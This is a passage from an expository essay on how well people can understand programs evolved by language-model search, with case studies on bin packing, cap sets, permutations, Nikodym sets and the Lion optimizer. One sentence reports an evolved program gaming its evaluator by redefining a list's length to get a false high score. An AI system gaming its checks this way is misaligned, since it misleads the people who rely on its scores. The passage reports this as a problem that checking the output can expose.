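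The search also undoes many of its own edits. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. For example, one program used simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer bad moves as a "temperature" falls, and multiplied the temperature by 0.99992 at each step. An edit changed this number to 0.99988, and another edit changed it back a few iterations later. The search then deleted and restored 0.99992 a second time. Despite the small difference between the two values, the temperature halves about every 8,700 steps with 0.99992 and every 5,800 with 0.99988. The value in the final program may depend on when the run stops.

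The format of the edits also affects how often numbers change. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that 20% of the changed lines brought back a deleted line with different numbers when a model wrote its edits as changes to the parent program. The share was 2% when the same model wrote out the whole program each time.

### Running the same prompt again

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score and gave a language model each program's original prompt ten more times. Nearly all of these replays produced a working program, but it was almost never the original one. The median replay reached 76% of the original program's score.

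Pelleriti and colleagues infer that the improvement is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. The 76% figure doesn't quite show this, because it is a share of the whole score, not the improvement. If the previous best program had already reached 90% of the new record, a replay at 76% would have scored lower than that program. In one of their examples the replays reached 96%, but the label "parent-revert" suggests they had mostly gone back to the parent program.

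Still, the replays make it harder to say why a given line is in a program. The line got there because a language model proposed it and the program containing it scored well. Another draw from the same prompt would have put a different line there, and that program might have scored about as well. A reader who assumes that every line has a purpose may therefore invent reasons for lines that hardly matter.

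It is more useful to remove the line and measure how the score changes. Removing one part of a system to measure what it contributes is called an *ablation*. Comparing several successful replays could also help, since a feature they all share is more likely to explain the score than a line found in only one.

### The tuning gap

Pelleriti and colleagues also asked how much of a run's progress someone could get by tuning numbers alone. They write a program p as a structure s with a list of adjustable numbers θ plugged into it:

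p = s(θ).

If f is the score, the best that an existing structure s₀ can do with any choice of numbers is its tuning ceiling:

C(s₀) = max f(s₀(θ)), taken over all allowed θ.

The *tuning gap* is the difference between the best score of the whole evolutionary run and this ceiling:

Δ(s₀) = f(best program of the run) − C(s₀).

A large positive gap means the run found a structure that the earlier program could not match, whatever numbers it used. A gap of zero or less means tuning the earlier program's numbers would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

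To estimate the ceiling, they took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and had a language model choose up to eight numbers to tune in each program. It could choose step sizes, penalty weights and cooling rates, but not π or the number of circles to pack. An optimizer then tested 24 settings, eight chosen at random and 16 based on earlier results.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. For 15 programs, the tuned score was also compared with the run's final best score, and it matched or beat that score in 13 cases. The largest gain came on a problem about spreading points out in a triangle, where the whole run had reached 0.521 and tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. The gap in that case is −0.365 or lower.

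The six failures show that 24 tests are too few to find the true ceiling, which can't be below a program's original score because the original numbers are one of the allowed choices. So the true ceilings are probably higher than the measured ones, and tuning may account for even more of the progress. But the optimizer could also raise the number of iterations or restarts, so some tuned programs may have done better just by searching longer.

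The result suggests that the later part of these runs added little that tuning couldn't. Structure may still matter, since the intermediate programs already contained whatever structure the run had found by then. The result also complicates comparisons between search systems, because a program with more adjustable numbers may leave more room for tuning. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) likewise warns that one system's apparent advantage can come from something other than the search, such as domain knowledge in the setup.

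Some systems leave the numbers to a separate tuner from the start. Van Stein, Vermetten and Bäck (2024), in *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics*, had the language model list a program's adjustable numbers so that a standard tuning tool could set them. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, split the work the same way to evolve rules for a compiler. One such rule determines when to copy a function's code into the place that calls it, which affects the size of the finished program.

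When the language model chose both the logic and the numbers, the best rule after a day and a half of searching made a test program 5.23% smaller than the compiler's hand-written rule did. When a separate tuner chose the numbers, the search passed 5% in about five hours and ended with a larger reduction than the first search. Much of the speedup came from not having to rebuild the compiler for each new set of numbers. Using a separate tuner also lets readers see which numbers came from tuning, though not why those values work.

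### Retuning the bin-packing rules

An earlier study of bin packing, *Beyond the Hype*, seems to suggest the opposite. Sim, Renau and Hart retuned the numbers in five evolved rules and gained almost nothing. Three of the rules were c12, c14 and the EoH formula. The other two were FS2, their name for another FunSearch rule for evenly spread item sizes, and EoC, which came from a version of EoH that evolved only code.

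They gave a standard tuning tool 5,000 evaluations per rule on five sequences of items, drawn from the distribution that the rule had evolved on. EoC has only two numbers, so they tried every combination and found nothing better than the original. The table shows how many bins the other four used beyond the theoretical minimum:

| Rule | Items per sequence | BestFit | Rule as evolved | Rule after retuning |
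|---|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.71% |
| c12 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 5.16% |
| FS2 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.20% | 5.40% |
| FS2 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 3.84% | 3.97% |
| c14 | 1,000 | 4.63% | 3.66% | 3.52% |
| c14 | 10,000 | 4.00% | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| EoH | 1,000 | 4.63% | 2.18% | 2.17% |
| EoH | 10,000 | 4.00% | 0.56% | 0.56% |

Three of the four rules hardly changed, but c12 lost nearly all of its advantage and performed about as well as BestFit. The tool could have chosen the original thresholds, so a perfect tuner would have done at least as well as the evolved rule.

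There are two likely reasons the tool missed them. First, it could set each of c12's ten cut-offs anywhere between the previous cut-off and 100. If it drew the first one evenly from that range, the value would exceed 21 about four times out of five, and every later cut-off would be higher still. Second, the test sequences may have provided too little evidence. A sequence of 120 items fills about 48 bins, so five of them fill about 240. At that length, c12's advantage over BestFit is half a percentage point, or roughly one bin in 240.

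Sim, Renau and Hart call the evolved rules robust because retuning changed their average results over a large benchmark by only a few percent. But on the kind of data c12 was made for, the same branches with different thresholds are no better than a textbook rule.

### How much the numbers matter

Pelleriti and colleagues tuned programs from the middle of a run, which left room for improvement, while Sim, Renau and Hart tuned the winners of finished searches. The winners' numbers had already been through many rounds of selection, which probably explains why a second round of tuning on the same kind of data found little to improve. A number can strongly affect the score and still be impossible to improve, as the thresholds in c12 show.

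The numbers also serve different purposes in different tasks. In the mathematical tasks, many of them control how a program searches for one good object, such as how fast a temperature falls. Once the program has found that object, it doesn't need to work on any other problem. The numbers in a packing rule affect where each future item goes, so their best values depend on those items.

Herrmann and Pallez found that many settings of their two thresholds worked about equally well. This is compatible with the c12 result, because c12 can tolerate small changes to the thresholds that matter and still fail when a tuner moves them far away. Herrmann and Pallez had first worked out which two boundaries mattered and tried sensible ranges for both, while the tuning tool had to place ten boundaries without knowing that most of them were irrelevant.

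### How the rules fail on new data

Sim, Renau and Hart also tested the five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 bin-packing problems from 12 data sets. BestFit came first, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the theoretical minimum. The evolved rule c14 came last, using 113.21% more, which is over twice the minimum. It also came last on a data set that, like its training data, had bins of 100 units and Weibull item sizes, though with different parameters.

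Retuning improved c14's average by less than 1%. *Beyond the Hype* suggests that no amount of tuning could fix such specialised rules, but the experiment doesn't test this, because the tuning used data like the original training data rather than the data the rules failed on.

A small example shows how c14 can do so badly. Suppose every item has size 20 and each bin holds 100, so that five items fill a bin, and the first few items have each gone into a separate bin, leaving 80 units free in each. For an item of this size, c14's central formula gives f(80) = 36.8 and f(100) = 26.25. Because c14 subtracts neighbouring scores, an open bin that follows another open bin gets 0, and the first open bin gets less than that. The first empty bin gets 36.8 − 26.25 = 10.55, the highest score, so the next item goes there. The same happens with every later item, so c14 puts each item in its own bin and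 uses five times as many bins as necessary. BestFit would fill every bin. Even Herrmann and Pallez's summary of c14 fails to predict this, since following it would put at least three items in each bin.

The threshold rule c12 came second in the same benchmark, but this is weak evidence that its thresholds are good in general. Nine of the 12 data sets have bins of 1,000 units or more, where a leftover gap of 21 units or less is rare. The evolved thresholds therefore seldom matter, and c12 behaves almost like FirstFit, which is largely why it avoids very poor results on new data.

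A reader of the code alone might have predicted the opposite. The cut-offs in c12 are fixed amounts of space that look suited to one bin size. The rule in c14 looks more adaptable, because doubling all sizes doubles the main term of its score and leaves the order of that term's values unchanged.

Newer language models have not solved the problem. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to evolve new packing rules on five Weibull sequences, then tested them on five other distributions. The table gives the results for 5,000 items and bins of 200 units, again as bins used beyond the theoretical minimum. The EoH column is for a new rule from that system, not the older formula.

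| Item sizes | BestFit | EoH | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.72% | 5.18% | 1.95% |
| Normal | 2.80% | 6.31% | 2.91% |
| Lognormal | 1.91% | 1.32% | 1.25% |
| Exponential | 0.30% | 5.30% | 0.31% |
| Triangular | 3.01% | 5.77% | 1.92% |
| Average | 1.95% | 4.78% | 1.67% |

The new EoH rule beat BestFit when item sizes were lognormal but used far more bins than BestFit when they were exponential. Both distributions contain many small items and a few large ones, so knowing the rough shape of the new data wouldn't have been enough to predict whether the rule would beat BestFit.

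Liu and colleagues' system, RAISE, regularly looks for item distributions that are close to the training data but on which the current best rule does badly, and adds them to the tests. The resulting rule is sturdier but no easier to explain. Its score combines five terms with the weights 0.72, 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 and 2.5, and the terms contain further constants. One term is named `mid_sliver_penalty`, but the code adds it to the score, and it is largest when no space is left over, so it acts as a bonus for tight fits.

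Liu and colleagues argue that the rule succeeds because it mostly measures leftover space as a fraction of the space available, whereas a fixed number of units would mean something different in a bin of 100 than in a bin of 400. This is plausible, but their ablations removed parts of the search method, not parts of the rule, so they don't test this explanation. Fractions also aren't always the right choice. With the item sizes that c12 evolved on, a gap of 19 units is useless in a bin of any size.

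Evolved programs can also fail without any deliberate change in the data. AtCoder scores contest programs on hidden test cases as well as public ones. Pelleriti and colleagues used the hidden cases to rescore 30 results from their contest runs, and found that nine had improved on the public cases but become worse on the hidden ones. On one problem, one search system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases and another lost 1,610. These programs had changed in structure as well as in their numbers, so the numbers may not have caused every loss.

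Some evolved rules do keep working on new code. The compiler rule from Magellan still reduced program size by 5.75% to 5.95% on four versions of the test program collected over consecutive months, and it worked on more than ten other programs. Chen and colleagues can explain part of this success. The rule readily copies a function into the place that calls it when there is only one such place, because the compiler can then delete the original. That saves space in almost any program, whatever the exact tuned numbers are.

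A reason of this kind ties a number or a decision to some feature of the problem, so readers know which changes to watch for. The derivation of the constant in the square-root code, for example, ties it to a storage format. An unexplained constant comes only with a score, averaged over the evaluator's test cases. A reader cannot tell from the number 0.72 whether it depends on the smallest item, the size of the bins or the length of the sequence. If one of these changes, the program still runs and produces a valid packing, but it may use too many bins.

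Herrmann and Pallez could adapt their two-threshold rule because they knew what each threshold was for. They chose new values for every distribution they tried, and the best version of the rule beat BestFit and all the evolved rules each time. On one of the new distributions, a Weibull with larger items, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on their chart.

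## Mathematical programs that taught their readers something

Evolved programs in pure mathematics are easier to judge than packing rules, which have to handle items nobody has seen yet. The mathematical programs usually output a finished object, such as a set of points, and anyone can check that it obeys the rules and measure its size. The best evidence that people can learn from evolved code comes from this kind of work, starting with FunSearch's results on cap sets.

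### Cap sets and admissible sets

Lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, can be treated as points in an n-dimensional grid. Three points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are either all equal or all different. A *cap set* is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any fifth point would complete a line. For example, 22 lies on a line with 00 and 11.

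The largest cap set has 4 points in two dimensions and 112 in six. Nobody knows the exact maximum beyond six dimensions, so mathematicians study how fast it grows, trying to find the number C for which the maximum in n dimensions is roughly Cⁿ. Lists made only of 0s and 1s give 2ⁿ points, so C is at least 2, and a theorem by Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt shows that it is below 2.756. One way to raise the lower bound is to find a good cap set and multiply it by itself, joining its lists end to end in every combination. But *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that no single cap set can reach the best possible growth rate this way.

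The stronger lower bounds rely on *admissible sets*. As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains, an admissible set is a small object that serves as a recipe for combining known cap sets into much larger ones. It is also a set of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s, but with different rules:

1. For any two lists, taken in either order, there is a position where the first has a 0 and the second doesn't.
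2. For any three lists, there is a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one other digit.

The lists 012, 201 and 120 form an admissible set. Each has its 0 in a different position, and the first position contains a 0, a 2 and a 1. The lists 011, 101 and 110 have their 0s in the same places but break the second rule, because every position contains one 0 and two 1s.

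A full-size set I(n, w) has one list for every way of choosing which w of the n positions are nonzero. The example above is an I(3, 2). An I(12, 7) has 792 lists, and each list can be filled in 128 ways because each of its seven nonzero digits can be 1 or 2.

### The symmetry in FunSearch's program

FunSearch evolved priority functions that score each possible list. A fixed program then went through the lists from highest score to lowest, adding each one that broke no rule. One of these functions produced a full I(12, 7). The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* includes the function's code and explains how the researchers read it.

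The function loops over the positions i of a list of twelve digits called `el` and subtracts small amounts such as 0.9 or 0.98 raised to some power. Nobody has explained these numbers, but the researchers noticed a pattern in how the function used i. Apart from looking up digits, it used i only in the form `i % 4`, the remainder after dividing by 4, and it compared `el[i]` only with `el[i - 4]`. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so the twelve positions fall into four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). Rotating the three digits within a group leaves the score unchanged.

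To see this more clearly, the researchers evolved the function further, with a tiny penalty for each high-scoring list that the rules kept out of the set. They hoped a function that described the set more tightly would be easier to understand. The new function was longer, so it would have scored worse on a measure of simplicity based on length, and it had two more unexplained constants, 6.3 and 2.2. But many of its conditions compared `el[i]`, `el[i - 4]` and `el[i - 8]`, which made the groups easy to see.

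A symmetric score doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because the program skips lists that break a rule and might skip one rotation of a list but not another. So the researchers checked the set and found that the rotations leave it unchanged. They estimated that fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets have this symmetry, yet all three successful runs they analysed found one that does. This is probably because a short program that loops over positions tends to treat them alike.

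They then rewrote the problem so that FunSearch looked only for symmetric sets. Up to rotation, a group of three digits can take just seven forms in such a set, so with 24 positions there are at most 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) combinations to consider instead of 3²⁴ (about 282 billion). The bound on C rose as follows, including one later result from *X-evolve* (2025), another system that searches with a language model:

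| Lower bound on C | Source |
|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Yves Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Fred Tyrrell, using a full I(11, 7) found with a logic solver |
| 2.2194 | FunSearch, full symmetric I(15, 10) with 3,003 lists |
| 2.2200 | FunSearch, partial symmetric set with 21 positions |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, partial symmetric set with 24 positions and 237,984 lists |
| 2.2203 | *X-evolve*, partial set with 27 positions and 1,270,863 lists |

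Small differences in C matter because C is raised to the power n. In 1,000 dimensions, increasing C from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the guaranteed cap set about 2.7 times as large. The record may have changed again, since *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites a further bound that Eric Naslund announced in September 2026.

There is good evidence that the symmetry made the difference. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch could not find a full I(15, 10) without the symmetry, but did so in two of five runs with it. The functions behind the new records are no clearer than the old one, though. The one for 24 positions contains the unexplained numbers 0.95 and 0.02. The one for 21 positions sets a variable called `coeff` to 0, never changes it, and later adds a term multiplied by its square, so that term is always zero. The researchers used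 what they learned from an intermediate program to get a better result, without having to understand the program that produced it.

### A cap set that people can describe but not explain

FunSearch also searched for a cap set directly and found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked at the points in the order the program had added them. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero digits and the last 128 had five. The code's scores depended heavily on whether certain pairs of digits were equal, such as the second and the last, so the team counted how many of three such equalities held for each point. They found that a zero-free point is in the set exactly when at least two of them hold. With some more work they wrote the whole set down explicitly, and it resembled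 the Hill cap, the known 112-point set in six dimensions.

Fawzi and Romera Paredes quote Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch, as saying of such programs, "When I study them, I learn something". But here the team learned a description, which still includes a list of 24 allowed sets of nonzero positions and another of eight allowed sets of zeros, with no stated reason for either. Two years later, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* that they had found no satisfying story of why this cap set is so large, and that there may not be one.

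### Programs that must work for every size

Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve can choose between two kinds of program. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, mostly in search mode, where the programs look for a single good object. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so the final result often comes from a chain of different programs, each suited to one stage of the search.

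In what the team calls *generalizer mode*, the program has to construct a good object for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but the team says it led to some of their most exciting results. A program can't store a separate answer for every size, so it needs a pattern. They also found that programs generalized better when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n.

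People have also learned from search mode. An object that AlphaEvolve found this way for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a member of the team. But the patterns that people turned into general constructions by reading code came mainly from programs that worked for many sizes.

Ellenberg and colleagues found a constant in an evolved program after testing it on a second size. They were looking for pairs of permutations (reorderings of n numbers) with a large *d-invariant*, a whole number from algebra that is quick to compute. FunSearch evolved a program on n = 11 that scored 17. One of its lists started at `n // 3`, which is n divided by 3 and rounded down. The program did badly on n = 13, so they started a new run from it, which produced a program that used `n // 4` instead and scored 21. Each expression equals 3 at the size it evolved on. They tried other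 starting values by hand and found that it seemed best to start at 3 for every n, which gave a score of 2n − 5.

They already knew constructions about that good, so they moved to AlphaEvolve, scored programs on every n from 10 to 50, and left it running overnight. The resulting program did much better, and its scores grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. It was long, and most of it did nothing useful. One routine almost never ran, and an elaborate search over possible constructions always chose the same one.

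When n is a power of 2, the part that did the work turned out to be simple. For n = 8, the first permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. To get it, write each position as a three-digit binary number and reverse the digits. Position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The second permutation is the same list backwards. For n = 2ᵐ, the pair scores m · 2ᵐ⁻¹:

| n | Best earlier construction | Reversed binary digits |
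|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

Within a few days the mathematicians explained why this works and proved it for every power of 2. They drew each permutation as dots in an n-by-n table and showed that the permutations between the two in a standard ordering are exactly those whose dots are spread evenly, in a precise sense. Choosing one of these permutations amounts to making m · 2ᵐ⁻¹ independent yes-or-no choices, so together they form a hypercube with that many dimensions. The mathematicians also showed that no hypercube of permutations can have more than twice as many dimensions. These results meet the strict standard for an explanation because they account for the gain and limit any further improvement.

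The evaluator's scoring nearly kept the pattern from being found. Earlier programs in the same run had reversed binary digits, but they scored poorly on sizes that are not powers of 2 and dropped out of the search. Between 10 and 50, only 16 and 32 are powers of 2. The pattern reappeared later in a program that also did reasonably well on the other sizes. The mathematicians had found the pair for n = 8 themselves before the experiment, without noticing the pattern.

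### From eight surfaces to a theorem

In the work on Nikodym sets, the program's construction was only a starting point. The setting is a three-dimensional grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and wrap around. A *Nikodym set* is a set of grid points such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to find a Nikodym set that leaves out as many points as possible.

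*New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how the result came about. AlphaEvolve, working in generalizer mode, left out eight surfaces of the form z = xⁱ · y, with i running from −4 to 4 and skipping 0. Each surface has about p² points, so this removes about 8p² points from the set. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, replaced the limit of 4 with an adjustable number and gave an argument, which it described as non-rigorous, that about 2 log p surfaces could be left out, where log is the natural logarithm.

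People who inspected the argument then saw that the surfaces weren't needed for a saving of this size. About p² lines pass through each point, and only one of them has to survive. Suppose each grid point is left out at random with probability 2 log p / p. A line then survives with probability

(1 − 2 log p / p)ᵖ⁻¹ ≈ 1/p²,

so about one line per point survives on average. Leaving out very slightly fewer points makes it almost certain that every point keeps a line. This is easy to prove, and it saves about 2p² log p points.

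To do better than chance, the surfaces have to miss more lines than randomly chosen points would. Deep Think estimated how often a line misses a surface of a given degree (the highest power in its equation). The probability should be about 1/2 for degree 2, 1/3 for degree 3 and 3/8 for degree 4, settling near 0.37 for high degrees. Deep Think had used 0.37, which gives the same saving as random points. The human readers noticed that degree 2 works best. If k quadratic surfaces are left out, a line misses all of them with probability 1/2ᵏ, so k can be as large as 2 log p / log 2, or about 2.89 log p.

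Deep Think found a problem. If a point lies on one of the quadratic surfaces, most lines through it meet the surface a second time, so those lines don't survive. Tao proved a slightly weaker result by putting some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures separately.

| What is left out | Points saved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces | 8p² | suggested by numerical tests |
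| Random points | 2p² log p | proved |
| Quadratic surfaces and random points | 2.44p² log p | proved |
| Quadratic surfaces, best case | 2.89p² log p | conjectured |

The useful part was the idea of removing surfaces defined by simple equations. The number 4 and the original surfaces do not appear in the theorem. Tao credits the AI tools with inspiring the construction, but wrote the final proof without them.

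For the related Kakeya problem, AI systems produced more of the explanation. A *Kakeya set* contains a line in every direction. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction to Deep Think, which proved that it works and derived a formula for its size, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a computer-checked proof. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves that nobody could have seen by reading the program line by line. This link explained why the size no longer followed a simple polynomial.

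### What mathematicians look at

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that mathematicians do not spend much of their time reading evolved code, although these cases might suggest otherwise. The researchers gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months and followed them through more than 2,300 experiments, using interviews, messages and usage logs.

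The programs were often over 1,000 lines long, and the participants rarely judged progress by reading them. Instead, they looked at the score chart, the objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. Short AI-written summaries were vague but helped people decide which programs deserved a closer look. Some participants kept an experiment running after it succeeded to see whether a simpler solution would turn up. One studied a promising branch of programs "to understand what this idea was".

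They also had to check whether a high score was real. One program got a false high score from the evaluator by redefining the length of a list. Checking the object a program produces can expose this kind of trick even if nobody understands the rest of the code.

Most of the study's authors work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, and they didn't measure how well participants understood the results. But the participants had little reason to understate how often they read the code. The hypercube paper came out of this study, so its authors were probably unusual in reading a program closely.

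### When there is no pattern to find

Readers learned very little from many of AlphaEvolve's improvements. For one problem about how a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, Georgiev and colleagues used a step function of 50,000 pieces to raise a lower bound from about 0.889 to 0.961. They describe the function as highly irregular and difficult even to plot.

Another problem is to overlap n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. Within an hour or two, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by Uri Keich for particular values of n. Its arrangements were irregular, while Keich's follow a recursive scheme. When the team asked for a readable program that would work for every n, AlphaEvolve did worse than Keich's construction for large n. It made progress after they suggested that construction as a starting point.

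Nobody found a pattern in these problems that could be stated without the program or the data, although the goals were as exact as in the cap set problem and the results as easy to check. In the successful cases the pattern can be stated in a few words: rotate the digits within each group, reverse the binary digits, remove quadratic surfaces. Mathematicians could work on these patterns without the program. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect it is no coincidence that their program was readable, beat earlier results by a wide margin and led to a general proof. They add that small improvements on well-studied problems are typically hard to interpret.

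An exact pattern is also easier to test than a rough one. The FunSearch team could check their symmetry on all 792 lists, whereas the best summary of the packing rule c14 is wrong in a fair number of cases. A proof can also cover untested sizes, where a pattern seen in small cases may fail. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell conjectured that a full admissible set I(n, w) exists for every n and every smaller w. FunSearch's results seemed to fit, with symmetric admissible sets found for every w in 3, 6, 9 and 12 dimensions. A few months later, *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters* (Pebody, 2024) proved the conjecture false by showing that, apart from four simple families, only finitely many full admissible sets exist.

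## The Lion optimizer, explained after it was found

Ellenberg and colleagues needed only days to prove why their evolved construction works, but a theory of Lion, a rule for training neural networks, took eight months. Google researchers ran the search that found Lion and published the rule in February 2023. A separate group at the University of Texas at Austin published the theory that October.

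Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often billions of numbers, to reduce the *loss*, a measure of its errors. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) into a change to each weight at every training step.

### From AdamW to 21 statements

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, generated programs by random mutation instead of with a language model. They started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer. In each round, the system picked two programs at random, copied the better one and changed the copy by inserting a statement, deleting one or altering an argument in one. The copy then replaced the oldest program. Statements could use about 45 mathematical functions, such as square root and hyperbolic cosine.

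The evaluator trained a tiny network with each new program, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. Programs that did well on tiny networks often did worse on larger ones, so the Google team retested the promising ones on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large. The whole search used about 3,000 chip-days.

They also ran a search that could change only the constants in AdamW, and it scored well below the full search despite having four times the computing power. Tuning constants therefore can't explain Lion's success in the search, although it could explain gains in the later part of many EvoTrace runs.

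By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a program typically did nothing. The raw version of Lion has 21 statements, and eight of them can't affect the result. Its last line, `lr = cos(v845)`, computes a number that the program never uses. An automatic check removed such statements, and people did the rest:

- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine, because the next training step overwrites its result before using it.
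- They removed a clipping operation and an arcsine after seeing no drop in quality without them. The arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself, which may be why it made no difference.
- They replaced three statements with one. The program squared a variable m, took the square root and divided m by the result, which gives m/|m|, or simply the sign of m.
- They merged two running averages into one.

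In the last change, the Google team also altered a constant. With gradient g, the raw program computes m = 0.1g + 0.9v and then v = −0.109g + 1.109m. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that v keeps about 0.998 of its old value at each step. The team rounded 1.109 to 1.1, which lowers 0.998 to 0.99 and shortens the span of gradients that v averages from roughly the last 560 steps to roughly the last 100. The value 0.99 therefore came from rounding what the search found, although the paper describes it as a discovery of the search.

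### One step by hand

The final program does three things to each weight θ, using the current gradient g and a running average of past gradients m:

1. c = 0.9m + 0.1g
2. new θ = θ − η · (sign(c) + λθ)
3. new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign of c is 1 if c is positive and −1 if it is negative. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The term λθ is *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Researchers usually write β₁ for the 0.9 and β₂ for the 0.99.

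For example, a weight could be 0.5, with m = 0.03, g = −0.4, η = 0.01 and λ = 1. The negative gradient means raising the weight would lower the loss, but the positive average means raising it would, on average, have increased the loss in recent steps.

1. c = 0.9 · 0.03 + 0.1 · (−0.4) = −0.013, so its sign is −1.
2. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 · (−1 + 0.5) = 0.505.
3. The new average is 0.99 · 0.03 + 0.01 · (−0.4) = 0.0257.

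The new gradient determines the direction in which the weight moves, even though the running average remains positive. If Lion used the sign of the new average instead, the weight would fall to 0.485. The gradient's size affects the update only through the sign of c, so a gradient of −400 would have moved the weight by the same amount.

AdamW keeps a second running average, of squared gradients, to scale the step for each weight. Lion doesn't keep this second average, which saves memory. In one of the Google team's examples, training an image model took 8 chips with Lion and at least 16 with AdamW.

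### What the discoverers could explain

The Google team could say what each line of the final program does, and they had tested some of the parts. In one test, they replaced the two constants with a single one and trained the image model ViT-B/16. It reached 79.5% accuracy with a constant of 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99, compared with 80.8% for Lion and 80.1% for AdamW. They concluded that Lion benefits from keeping a long history of gradients while giving extra weight to the newest one.

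They were less sure about the sign, but suggested that it adds noise to the updates, which helps the network do well on new data. As evidence, they trained the same model with each optimizer, without strong data augmentation. Lion's training loss was higher than AdamW's, at 0.75 against 0.61, but its accuracy on new images was about two points better. When they added random noise to the finished weights, the loss rose to 1.37 for Lion and 3.74 for AdamW. These results fit the suggestion but don't show that noise from the sign was the cause.

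They also listed cases where Lion gave little or no advantage, such as an older type of image network, very large language datasets and batches of fewer than 64 examples (a batch is the set of examples used to compute one gradient). They found these limits by testing, and had no proof even that Lion would reliably reduce the loss.

### A limit that the code never mentions

Chen, Liu and colleagues proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion with weight decay λ minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Here, "minimizes" means that the weights approach a point where no small permitted change would reduce the loss, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

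The limit, which is the easier half of the result, is 1 in the worked example because λ is 1. Suppose the gradients keep pushing the weight up, so that sign(c) is always −1. Each step then adds 0.01 · (1 − θ) to the weight, which is 0.005 when the weight is 0.5, 0.001 when it is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1. A weight that starts at 2 moves down by 0.01 on its first step, even though its gradient pushes up. Every step removes 1% of the remaining distance to the limit, so that weight is within 0.01 of the limit after about 460 steps.

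This works because the sign is never larger than 1, while the pull of weight decay grows with the weight. Once a weight exceeds 1/λ, the decay is always stronger. An optimizer that used the gradient itself would have no such limit, because a large enough gradient could outweigh any amount of decay.

It is harder to show that Lion minimizes the loss within these limits. The loss may rise for a while, because the running average can keep pushing a weight in a direction that has stopped being useful. The Texas team therefore looked for another quantity that always falls, which mathematicians call a *Lyapunov function*. With the Google team's signs, it is

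H = loss + k · Σ (|m| + λθm),

where k is a positive constant that depends on the other settings and the sum covers all the weights. Within the limits, λθ lies between −1 and 1, so |m| + λθm can't be negative, and it is zero when m is zero. The extra term works somewhat like the energy of a moving object, which can carry it uphill for a time. The Texas team proved that, if the steps are very small, H falls until the weights settle. For steps of ordinary size the proof leaves an error that shrinks with η.

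The effect of the limit depends on where the loss is lowest. If the minimum is at θ = 1.5, Lion with λ = 1 stops at 1. With λ = 0.5 the limit is 2, and the weight can settle at 1.5. The Texas team tried a similar problem with two weights, where the limit should matter once λ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The final loss began to rise at about λ = 0.6. They also trained a small image network with λ = 10, and all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps.

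The short program made this theory possible. The Google team chose to search for programs partly because they are easier to analyse than an optimizer that is itself a neural network. Pruning also helped, because the theorem covers the three formulas that remained and not the raw program with its clipping and arcsine.

But the three formulas contain neither H nor the number 1/λ. A reader who thought to ask whether there is a limit could derive it from the second formula in a few lines. The rest of the proof depends on inequalities from convex analysis, a field much older than Lion. The Texas team started from those inequalities and found H by "working backwards with some guesswork". They acknowledged that they still lacked an intuitive picture of how Lion moves and didn't know whether it was a coincidence that a random search had found a rule with such a theory behind it.

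### Later theory

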